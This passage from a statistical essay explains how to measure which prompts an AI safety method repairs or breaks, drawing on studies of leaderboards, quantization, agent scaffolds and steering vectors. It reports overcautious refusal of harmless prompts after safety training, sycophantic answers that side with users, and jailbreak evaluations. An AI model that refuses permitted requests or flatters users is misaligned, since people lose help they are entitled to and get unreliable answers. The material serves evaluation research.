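*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two models and votes for the better answer. A statistical model then gives each language model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

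| Source of the ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

Removing two of the 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. The two votes were losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. The gap between the top models must matter too, since they found that closely matched models swap places most easily. The change in first place therefore mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied.

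A removal count describes the worst case, since a fresh sample is unlikely to be missing exactly the 12 most helpful prompts. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail the check as less likely to hold in populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, rather than discarding them. For a safety benchmark, the list of removed prompts is often more useful than the count. If the 12 repaired prompts in the concentrated pattern all use one jailbreak template, the method has probably learned to recognise that template, and its effect on other attacks is unknown.

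### Subtracting the noise

The standard deviation of the paired differences measures how much a method's effect varies across prompts, but it also includes noise from sampling the answers. The amount of noise differs by prompt. With 20 answers per run, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.12 for a prompt whose unsafe rate rises from 0.08 to 0.68, and zero for a prompt that goes from always unsafe to always safe.

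An evaluator can estimate the noise from the answers themselves and subtract it. Write $\hat b_i$ and $\hat a_i$ for the observed unsafe rates from $K$ answers per run. The variance of the true changes is approximately

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \mathrm{Var}(d) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat b_i(1-\hat b_i)+\hat a_i(1-\hat a_i)}{K-1}.$$

The divisor is $K-1$ because observed rates make answers look slightly more consistent than they are. The formula therefore needs at least two answers per run.

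For 20 answers per run, the expected figures are as follows.

| | Observed variance | Noise variance | True variance | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.137 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.36 |

The correction matters most when the real spread is small. With only five answers per run, the uniform pattern would have an observed standard deviation of about 0.15, so the method would look very uneven even though its effect was the same everywhere. More prompts would not help, because the noise inflates the variance by the same amount at any $N$. Wang tested this with 500 maths problems, treating 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. Without the correction, estimates of the spread from five answers had a typical error of about 70%, even after Wang resampled the problems to reach 2,000. The correction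 reduced the error to an acceptable level.

A simpler approach is to measure the noise with two runs of the unmodified model. *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* recommends the equivalent for trials in people, which is to subtract the variance of the changes in the control group from the variance in the group that trained. For unsafe rates this can overcorrect, because a method that makes answers safer also makes them more consistent, so the runs of the unmodified model are noisier than the comparison they are meant to correct. In the uniform pattern, the rerun variance is 0.008 and the observed variance is 0.006, so the subtraction would give a negative result. The formula avoids this because it uses the rates from both runs.

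An evaluator needs the percentiles and removal counts as well as the corrected variance, because the variance does not describe the shape of the distribution. A standard deviation of 0.24 could come from 12 complete repairs or from moderate changes on every prompt.

### A model in which the effect varies by item

Researchers in education and medicine estimate the true spread with a *random-slope model*, which gives every item its own treatment effect. For a safety method, let $T$ be 0 for answers before the method and 1 for answers after it. The probability $p$ that an answer to prompt $i$ is unsafe follows

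$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + b_i + (\beta_1 + \zeta_i)\,T.$$

In this equation, $\beta_0$ is the baseline for an average prompt, and $b_i$ (here not the unsafe rate) is how far prompt $i$ departs from it. $\beta_1$ is the method's average effect, and $\zeta_i$ is how far its effect on prompt $i$ differs from that average. In the model, $b_i$ and $\zeta_i$ are normally distributed and may be correlated with each other. The standard deviation of $\zeta_i$ measures how much the effect varies across prompts.

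*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applied such a model to 24 trials of common antidepressants. This version adds a term for each patient and allows for more than two ratings. The items were the 17 symptoms on a standard depression scale, which clinicians had scored for 5,313 patients after six weeks. The drugs reduced symptoms, with an average effect of −0.204 on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation of the effect across symptoms was 0.18, almost as large as the average effect.

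They then calculated a range for the effect on a similar symptom that was not on the scale:

$$-0.204 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.034 + 0.003} = -0.581 \text{ to } +0.173.$$

The first number under the root is the variance between symptoms, and the second is the uncertainty about the average. The drugs could therefore help such a symptom a great deal or make it moderately worse. An evaluator could give the same kind of range for a safety method's effect on a new prompt. This range is often closer to what a developer wants to know than the interval for the average.

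Allowing the effect to vary also raised the standard error of the average from 0.027 to 0.052, because another scale with different symptoms could have given a different average. In simulations by Gilbert and colleagues, models that assumed a constant effect gave standard errors about half the correct size when effects varied a lot. The paired t-test on per-prompt rates avoids this problem because its standard error already includes the spread of the differences. But an evaluator who counts only the noise in the answers would report a standard error of 0.6 points for the mixed pattern with 20 answers per run, when the correct figure for claims about new prompts is 2.6.

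Half of the variance between symptoms came from the difference between six core symptoms, including low mood, guilt and loss of interest in activities, and the other 11. The core symptoms improved much more, with an effect of −0.376 compared with −0.111 for the rest. Antidepressants would therefore look more effective on a scale that contained only the core symptoms, without being any better. The effect of a safety method could likewise differ between harm categories, and a benchmark with many prompts from the category that the method handles best would overstate its benefit. Gilbert and colleagues cite an extreme case from a review of 15 education trials, in one of which a single test question accounted for 40% of the overall effect.

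The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes a normal distribution. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the concentrated pattern has 40% of prompts above zero, which would mean the method made them worse, but it harmed none. For the mixed pattern, the curve has 43% above zero, but the true figure is 10%. An evaluator should check the histogram before relying on a range from this model. The model suits methods that shift most prompts by varying amounts better than methods that fix a few prompts and leave the rest unchanged.

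### Why this is easier for models than for patients

Gilbert and colleagues could estimate an effect for each symptom because thousands of patients had a rating on it. But their data can't show which patients the drugs helped. The statistician Stephen Senn has long argued that a single before-and-after measurement isn't enough to tell whether a patient recovered because of the drug or would have recovered anyway.

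The changes always vary, so it is easy to mistake that variation for differences in response. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates this with a simulated trial of 30 patients in which the drug improved the average depression score by two points. Someone who looked only at the drug group could rank the patients by their change and conclude that some had responded and others had not, but the changes varied in the placebo group too. Someone reading a sorted bar chart of paired differences can make the same mistake.

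Sorting patients into "responders" and "non-responders" makes this worse. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* notes that a trivially small effect can raise the number of responders by pushing borderline patients over the threshold. Majority labels create the same problem for prompts, because a fall in a prompt's unsafe rate from 0.52 to 0.46 counts as a repair.

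The reliable solution is to give each patient both the treatment and the placebo more than once, and compare the difference between the two with the variation within each. *Response heterogeneity* says such trials are rare because they are usually too long and expensive and can be unethical. Each treatment must also wear off completely before the next begins, but the effects of some treatments, such as psychological therapy, may never wear off.

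These obstacles do not apply to a language model with saved weights, because the evaluator can return to the unmodified version at any time and a new conversation carries no memory of the previous one. Wang makes the same contrast, noting that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and that doctors cannot undo a treatment to collect a fresh sample. Collecting twenty answers from each version is therefore a repeated trial of a kind that is seldom possible in medicine.

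### Severity histograms do not show which prompts moved

Some safety papers report the distributions of results before and after an intervention instead of the distribution of per-item changes. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, for example, compares models trained to refuse harmful requests with models trained to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers from each model to each prompt. A judge model graded the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, and the paper plots the share of unsafe answers at each level.

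On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from the older model, o3, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These are shares of each model's own unsafe answers, and the two groups of answers may come from different prompts. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers before a safety method is applied, 43 of them moderately or highly harmful. That share could fall to 15% in at least three ways.

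| What the method did | Serious | Mild | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened 28 serious answers into mild ones | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Made 33 serious answers safe | 10 | 57 | 15% |
| Left the serious answers alone and caused 187 new mild failures | 43 | 244 | 15% |

OpenAI's other results rule out the last explanation for GPT-5 Thinking, because it gave fewer unsafe answers than o3. The paper also includes a severity distribution for all answers, including safe ones, which removes the problem of the changing denominator. New mild failures may still have had a small influence elsewhere, since they lower the serious share of unsafe answers without making any serious answer safer. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the new method gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests, and OpenAI describes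 the additional failures as probably less severe.

Even the severity distribution for all answers would look the same whether the method made the worst answers less severe or made them safe while causing milder failures on other prompts. OpenAI ran both models on the same prompts, so its data could distinguish these cases. A table with severity before in the rows and severity after in the columns, including a level for safe answers, would show how many prompts moved from each level to each other level. With four answers per prompt, the evaluator could enter the most severe one from each run. The same table built from two runs of the unmodified model would show how many of those moves are noise.

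## How often do gains and regressions cancel out in real comparisons?

Researchers who publish item-level counts nearly always find both gains and regressions, and the two often nearly cancel out. Most of these counts come from studies of accuracy, where researchers have compared old and new models item by item since at least 2020. Counts for safety are newer and rarer.

### New versions that fail where old ones succeeded

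The negative flip rate, $n_+/N$, is the fraction of all items that regressed. *Positive-Congruent Training* introduced it for image classifiers in 2020. In the 500-prompt example, the rate is zero in case A and 10% in case B.

The paper's main example compares two copies of one classifier, ResNet-152, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. Large upgrades also cause regressions. Moving from AlexNet, a much older design, to ResNet-152 cut the error rate sharply but still had a negative flip rate of 3%.

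A model that makes few errors cannot have many negative flips, so the paper also divides the negative flip rate by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated. In case B, 80% of prompts were safe before and 16% were unsafe after, so unrelated verdicts would produce 0.80 × 0.16 × 500 = 64 regressions. The actual number was 50, or 78% of that. For two training runs of a smaller image classifier, the figure was 30%. By this measure, a safety method with case B's counts would change which inputs fail more than retraining that classifier from scratch did.

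Regressions can be reduced by changing how the new model is trained. The paper's method penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. This cut the smaller classifier's negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. *FlipGuard* (2024) adapts the idea to preference training, in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. It pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour only on examples where a negative flip occurs.

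*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured negative flips, items that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, in language models that classify text. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, replacing BERT-base with BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of the items, eight times the net gain. But retraining BERT-base with a new random seed broke 2.32% of the items on the same test. On a test of grammatical judgement, the new seed broke slightly more items (3.36%) than the upgrade (3.16%).

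These results matter for any safety method that involves training. A rerun floor measures how much one trained model varies between runs, but it does not capture the variation between two models trained with the same recipe. Prompts that regressed after safety training may have done so only because of the random seed, and a second training run would show which regressions recur.

Regressions also seem to be most common when the average changes least. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studied updates to larger language models such as Llama, found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller.

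### Flips in compressed models

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted changes in both directions after compressing models. They mainly studied *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Their measure, *flips*, is churn, $(n_- + n_+)/N$, with correct and incorrect answers in place of safe and unsafe ones. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, while flips reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the rest of the computation at 16, produced a negligible number of flips.

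It is not obvious why gains and losses should balance. A model that gets most questions right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. On a four-option question, a correct answer can also change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the one correct option.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between gains and regressions with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In the largest Llama 2 chat model, the margin averaged 0.76 on questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change. One form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the correct answers. Wrong answers that changed also became correct more than a third of the time, because the model does not give the remaining options equal probability.

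Something similar probably happens with safety verdicts. In the 500-prompt example, 100 prompts start unsafe and 400 start safe, so gains and losses balance when unsafe verdicts change at four times the rate of safe ones. A method that does nothing useful could plausibly produce that ratio, because many safe verdicts are firm refusals and many unsafe ones are borderline. In case B, 70% of the unsafe verdicts and 12.5% of the safe ones changed, a ratio of 5.6.

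Any flip is a fault in a compressed model, because the model is supposed to substitute for the original. A safety method is supposed to change some answers, so the number of flips means little until the evaluator knows their direction. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts the answers that switch between biased and unbiased. Separately, it randomly swaps answers from before and after compression to test whether the average bias score changed.

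### Splitting a change into volume and direction

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, combine both quantities in one formula. They call an item that only the new model gets right a *leapfrog* and an item that only the old model gets right a *drop*. The *volume* is the number of leapfrogs plus the number of drops, and the *direction* $f$ is the share of these changes that are leapfrogs. Then

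$$\text{score}_{\text{new}} = \text{score}_{\text{old}} + \frac{\text{volume} \times (2f - 1)}{N}.$$

The formula is exact when each item has one yes-or-no verdict and the score is a plain average. If $f$ is one half, the score stays the same no matter how many verdicts change.

If the score is the share of safe answers, a repaired prompt in case B is a leapfrog. The volume is 120 and $f$ is 70/120, or 0.583, so the new score is 0.80 + 120 × 0.167/500 = 0.84. Case A reaches the same score with a volume of 20 and an $f$ of 1.

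The same arithmetic works for published results that give only the negative flip rate and the change in accuracy. In this table, a positive net change is an improvement.

| Comparison | Items that changed | Share of changes that were improvements | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4% | 100% | +4 points |
| Case B | 24% | 58% | +4 points |
| ResNet-152 trained twice | 10.4% | 50% | 0 |
| BERT-base to BERT-large, question matching | 6.0% | 53% | +0.35 points |
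| BERT-base to ALBERT, grammar | 15.2% | 29% | −6.3 points |
| 14 commercial models rerun unchanged | 5.4% | 48% | −0.2 points |

The last row uses Lee's reruns at temperature zero. Noise produces about as many repairs as regressions, so it adds changes and pulls $f$ towards one half without moving the score much. Case B could be case A with added noise. If 100 of its 120 changes were noise and split evenly, the other 20 would all be repairs. An $f$ of 0.58 is therefore not evidence that the method itself harms nearly as many prompts as it helps, unless a rerun has shown that the noise is small.

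Nikolić and colleagues used the formula to explain why a popular shortcut for choosing between compressed versions of a model fails. Instead of running benchmarks, people often look at how far each version's word probabilities have moved from the original's. Among 17 versions of a Qwen model that remained close to the original, this distance had a rank correlation of +0.94 with how many answers changed but only −0.14 with the direction of the changes, and its correlation with the overall score was zero. For 16 versions of a second model, Devstral, the three correlations were +0.55, −0.41 and −0.24. A greater distance reliably meant a worse score only among badly degraded versions.

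Part of this result follows from how they chose the versions. They defined "close" using a cutoff below which distance and score had no significant correlation. A second definition, which kept every version that scored at least 99% of the original's average, gave similar correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But including only versions with nearly equal scores also weakens any correlation. The link between distance and volume does not have this problem, and is enough to show that measuring how much a safety method changed a model's outputs cannot replace checking which way they changed.

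### Safety tests inside agent scaffolds

The fullest item-level data on safety tests come from the scaffolding study that Gringras released in March 2026 and revised in October. A *scaffold* is software that organises a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting up a task. Scaffolds are not safety methods, but the study has the same design as a paired comparison of safety interventions, because each model answers the same items with and without the scaffold.

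Six models available in February 2026 answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

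The verdict changed in 14.8% of 46,354 pairs of answers. These pairs come from three safety benchmarks and a control test of factual knowledge, but not the sycophancy test. Gringras scores the share of safe answers, so positive numbers below are improvements, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
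| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| **All four** | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic's average effect of −0.8 points, which met the study's standard for practical equivalence, combines a clear loss on social bias with a clear gain on misconceptions. The loss on BBQ, the social bias benchmark, also combines a gain and a loss. On questions whose accompanying passage does not contain the answer, where the unbiased response is that nobody can tell, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. Where the passage does contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A likely reason is that reviewing a model for bias leads it to answer "cannot be determined" too often. In a follow-up experiment with forceful instructions to check for bias, such responses to answerable questions rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

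The 6.7-point gain on XSTest and OR-Bench needs similar care. The test has 375 harmless requests, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse. If a model's refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points on both kinds, it would gain 7.5 points from the harmless requests and lose 2.5 from the harmful ones, so its score would rise by 5. Map-reduce did reduce both kinds of refusal in some models. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, while Llama 4's on harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Someone who read only the total would think safety had improved.

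Gains and losses also nearly cancelled on the control test, which consists of factual questions about AI. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the verdicts changed, the highest share of any benchmark, but the net effect was −0.8 points. Across 3,000 pairs, that is roughly 450 improvements and 475 deteriorations. The two-option format contributes to this churn because any change of answer changes the verdict, whereas on a four-option test a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves the verdict unchanged.

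This small net effect is itself an average of gains and losses across models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.8 points on the control, rising from 49.2% (about chance) to 60.0%, so the other five models must have lost about 3 points on average.

### The sycophancy result

The sycophancy test has 500 questions in which a user describes their background and views and then asks for the model's opinion. An answer counts as non-sycophantic if it resists the user's position. Gemini is missing from this test because the requests went to the wrong version of the model.

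| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **All five** | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus lost a net 84 questions and Llama 4 gained a net 94, which almost cancel in the overall change of +0.4 points. A company that uses only one of these models learns almost nothing about that model from the average.

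Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote for map-reduce. A text search sorted the pairs into two groups by whether the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. The counts below cover only the 2,473 pairs with a usable answer in both conditions, which is why the net change is +0.24 points here and +0.4 in the comparison of averages.

| | Views not repeated | Views repeated | All pairs |
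|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,528 | 945 | 2,473 |
| Improved | 241 | 95 | 336 |
| Worsened | 176 | 154 | 330 |
| Churn | 27.3% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Share of changes that were improvements | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Net change | +4.3 points | −6.2 points | +0.24 points |
| p-value (McNemar, continuity-corrected) | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.85 |

More than a quarter of the verdicts changed, but the changes split 336 to 330 between the two directions, so McNemar's test on all the pairs detects no difference. The two groups have almost the same amount of change and differ only in its direction.

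Gringras warns against concluding that repeating the user's views makes a model more sycophantic, or that hiding those views from the sub-questions would help, because the groups depend on what the models wrote during the map-reduce run. A model already inclined to agree with the user on a question may be more likely both to bring up the user's views and to side with them. The repetition would then accompany the sycophancy without causing it. Hiding the views from the sub-questions also wouldn't hide them from the final call, which receives the whole original question.

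The groups also contain different mixtures of models. Opus repeated the user's views on 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 on only 25.8%, so Llama 4's large improvement falls mostly in the first group. If each model had changed by its own average in both groups, the first group would still have improved by about 2.3 points and the second would have worsened by about 2.5. The mixture of models therefore accounts for nearly half of the 10.5-point gap between the groups.

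The p-values are also too small, because they were calculated as if five models' answers to the same question were independent. A proper test of the explanation would remove the user's views from the sub-questions for a random half of the items. Splitting the items by something fixed in advance, such as topic, would also avoid sorting by the outcome, but it would not show why the topics differ.

### How much of this churn could be noise?

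The scaffolding study does not report running an unchanged model twice under the same conditions, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the 14.8% is random variation in the models' answers. Five of the six models ran at temperature zero, which reduces this variation but does not remove it. Users cannot set the temperature for the sixth, GPT-5.2.

As a partial check on the judge, the study used it to score a set of answers again, and 10,683 of 10,870 labels (98.3%) stayed the same. Only XSTest and OR-Bench used a judge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, so judge noise cannot explain the churn on the other benchmarks.

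Reruns from other work give a rough estimate of the answer noise. If 5.4% of verdicts changed on a rerun, as in Lee's test of 14 commercial models, noise would account for about a third of the 14.8% and about a sixth of the 30.9% on the factual control. The true shares could be lower, because short multiple-choice answers tend to be steadier, or higher, because map-reduce chains several calls together and a small difference in the first can alter everything after it. A useful noise floor would require rerunning both the direct condition and each scaffold.

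Noise moves items in both directions, so it is a poor explanation for large net effects such as Opus's loss of 84 questions or the 19-point drop on TruthfulQA. Part of the TruthfulQA drop occurred because the calls that answered sub-questions were rarely given the answer options. The balanced results are harder to interpret. On the factual control, map-reduce may have helped on some questions and hurt on others for reasons that would recur, or it may only have made the models guess again on questions they were unsure about.

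A rerun at temperature zero cannot distinguish flips specific to the intervention from flips that any similar disturbance would cause, because an unsure model may repeat its guess. Distinguishing them requires a control that disturbs the model by a similar amount in an irrelevant way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantization with other weight changes of matched size to see which shifts in safety behaviour come from quantization in particular. For a scaffold, the equivalent might be a chain of calls that only restates the question.

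### What studies of safety training report

Few studies of safety training publish counts of repaired and regressed prompts. Most report average scores before and after training, often on several benchmarks.

When a method works very well, the averages alone show that few prompts can have regressed. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on adversarial prompts reduced one 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers to jailbreak attempts from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, depending on how the researchers chose the training prompts. If each prompt gets one verdict, at most 3.1% of the prompts can have regressed, since every regressed prompt gets a harmful answer after training, and at least 8.4% must have been repaired.

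The regressions in that study were on harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% on ordinary ones. A paired analysis that included only harmful prompts would have made the method look nearly flawless. Evaluators who want to see what a safety method makes worse need to include harmless prompts and count unjustified refusals as a separate type of failure.

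Averages over many models can mislead in the same way as averages over items. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes a small patch to restore safety in models that other people have retrained, and reports its main results as mean scores for groups of models. Before applying the patch, Han and Takahashi measured how far eight relatives of a small Llama model had drifted from the standard version. On cybersecurity misuse, the eight models were less safe by 4.8 points on average. Four were less safe, by up to 34.5 points, and four were safer, by up to 16.2. The 34.5-point gap came from the base model, which never received the standard version's instruction training. Excluding the base model, the other seven were less safe by an average of 0.6 points.

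*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete reporting of safety flips. It examined models that send each piece of text through a few of many internal sub-networks, called experts. Operators can make such a model faster by using fewer experts. The study ran nine models on 472 harmful requests and counted *forward flips* (safe to harmful, or regressed) and *reverse flips* (harmful to safe, or repaired). It tested each change with the exact McNemar test and applied Holm's correction to its 21 main comparisons.

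With a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, cutting the experts by about a third raised the share of harmful answers from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, the worst-affected model. The share also rose significantly in two other models, while two became safer. In the three models that became significantly less safe, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, the researchers' fix, brought the change in harmful answers in those three models to between −2.1 and +1.3 points.

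Potraghloo and colleagues also reran seven of the original models with the prompts in a different order, four times under each of three ways of presenting the requests. In these 84 comparisons of a model with itself, the net change was never more than 2.75 points, or 13 of 472 requests. The changes that remain after the fix are within that range, and a two-point improvement from a safety method on the same requests would be too.

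For two of the models, two people then labelled both answers to every request whose verdict had changed, without knowing which version had produced each answer. By their labels, the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points instead of 18.4, so about a quarter of the apparent harm came from errors by the judge. Such errors are concentrated among the changed items, because mislabelling one of two equally safe answers is enough to make an item count as changed. Checking only those items takes little work, but it misses real changes that the judge overlooked, so a reviewer should also read a sample of the items whose verdicts stayed the same.

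## How often does steering push single prompts the wrong way?

In steering, the developer adds a fixed vector of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs, leaving its weights and instructions unchanged. The effect on a single prompt is unusually easy to measure. Researchers have found that vectors with a clearly positive average effect still push about a sixth to two fifths of multiple-choice prompts in the unwanted direction.

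### Building a steering vector

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *steering vector* is the average difference in activations between answers that show a trait and answers that don't.

The usual training data are questions with two answer options. An example in Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests for short-sightedness by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The developer runs the model on the question once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activations $h$ at one layer each time. With $n$ questions $x_j$, answers $y_j^+$ that show the trait and answers $y_j^-$ that don't, the vector is

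$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[h(x_j, y_j^+) - h(x_j, y_j^-)\big].$$

To steer, the developer replaces $h$ with $h + \lambda v$ at the same layer each time the model produces a word. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ steers away from the trait.

### The effect on one prompt

Before it picks a word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, the *logit*. For prompt $i$, the outcome is the gap between the logits of the two options:

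$$m_i(\lambda) = \text{logit}(y_i^+) - \text{logit}(y_i^-).$$

At zero the options are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of the trait-showing answer by about 2.7.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this gap at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is the prompt's *steerability*. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope simplifies to

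$$s_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\lambda_k\, m_i(\lambda_k).$$

A positive slope means that the vector has the intended effect, which is the reverse of the sign convention for unsafe rates. A prompt with a negative slope is a *wrong-way prompt*, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the paired difference $m_i(1) - m_i(0)$ instead. The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose a prompt's gap is 2 without steering, 1.5 at strength 1 and 0 at strength −1. A line fitted to those three points has a slope of +0.75, but the paired difference is −0.5 because adding the vector made the trait less likely. The paired difference is the better measure for a team that only adds the vector.

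### What lies behind a good average

Tan and colleagues examined single prompts rather than averages. They tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 datasets, mostly of questions about a model's personality, beliefs and attitudes to matters such as being shut down. For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, steering pushed nearly half of the prompts the wrong way. The distribution of slopes usually had one peak for behaviours with a high median slope, but more often had two for those with a low median, and in some cases one of the two was below zero.

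In the datasets where steering pushed about half the prompts the wrong way, the vector had probably failed to capture the trait at all, since a vector of random numbers would do the same.

Smaller shares of prompts pushed the wrong way are more troubling, because the average effect can still look excellent. If the effects roughly follow a normal curve and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is 2.3 times their mean. With 500 prompts, that mean is more than nine standard errors above zero, so a paired t-test would give a highly significant result.

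Braun and colleagues found similar shares. They trained vectors for 36 of these behaviours on Llama 2 in seven ways, which differed in whether the training prompts included a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. All seven methods raised the average, and none was clearly best, but each moved between 29% and 43% of test prompts the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun's thesis reports wrong-way shares of 9.5% to 22.5% even for the six behaviours that responded best, which had average effects of 2.1 to 3.2 logits.

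### Option A, option B

Tan and colleagues traced part of the spread to the format of the questions. They had balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B and, where it applied, Yes as often as No, but the vectors still worked better in some formats than others. Steering was more effective when the desired answer was B for questions about accepting a neutral change of goals, and when it was A for questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. Models were generally easier to steer towards Yes than No. The answer's letter and whether it was Yes or No explained much of the variance in the slopes in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

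An ordinary preference for the letter A cannot cause this, because it adds the same amount to $m_i$ at every strength and so drops out of the slope. For the same reason, recalibrating the model's answer scores doesn't fix the problem.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode the format as well as the behaviour. This could happen even with balanced data. The activation difference includes a component for "B rather than A" when the trait-showing answer is B, and the reverse component when it is A. These cancel in the average only if they are equally large. Suppose they are not, and the trait itself contributes 0.5 to every slope, while the leftover letter component adds 1 when the desired answer is B and subtracts 1 when it is A. Half the prompts then have a slope of 1.5 and half have a slope of −0.5. The distribution has two peaks, and steering pushes half the prompts the wrong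 way even though the average slope is 0.5.

An evaluator can separate the trait's contribution from the option letter's by asking each question twice with the options swapped. The average of the two slopes is the trait's contribution (0.5), and half the difference between them is the letter's (1). Ordinary conversations have no option letters, so a vector that gets most of its effect from the letters may do very little there.

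### Predicting which behaviours steer badly

Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models' average slopes. Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the training activations, comparing directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Steering had larger effects and sent fewer prompts the wrong way when the activation differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions to the steering vector.

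Disagreement also makes the vector shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. If every difference has length $\ell$ and their average cosine similarity with the vector is $c$, the vector's length is $c\,\ell$. In Braun's thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. This implies a $c$ of about 0.5 in the best cases and less than 0.25 in the worst. More data of the same kind would hardly help, since about 150 questions were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours.

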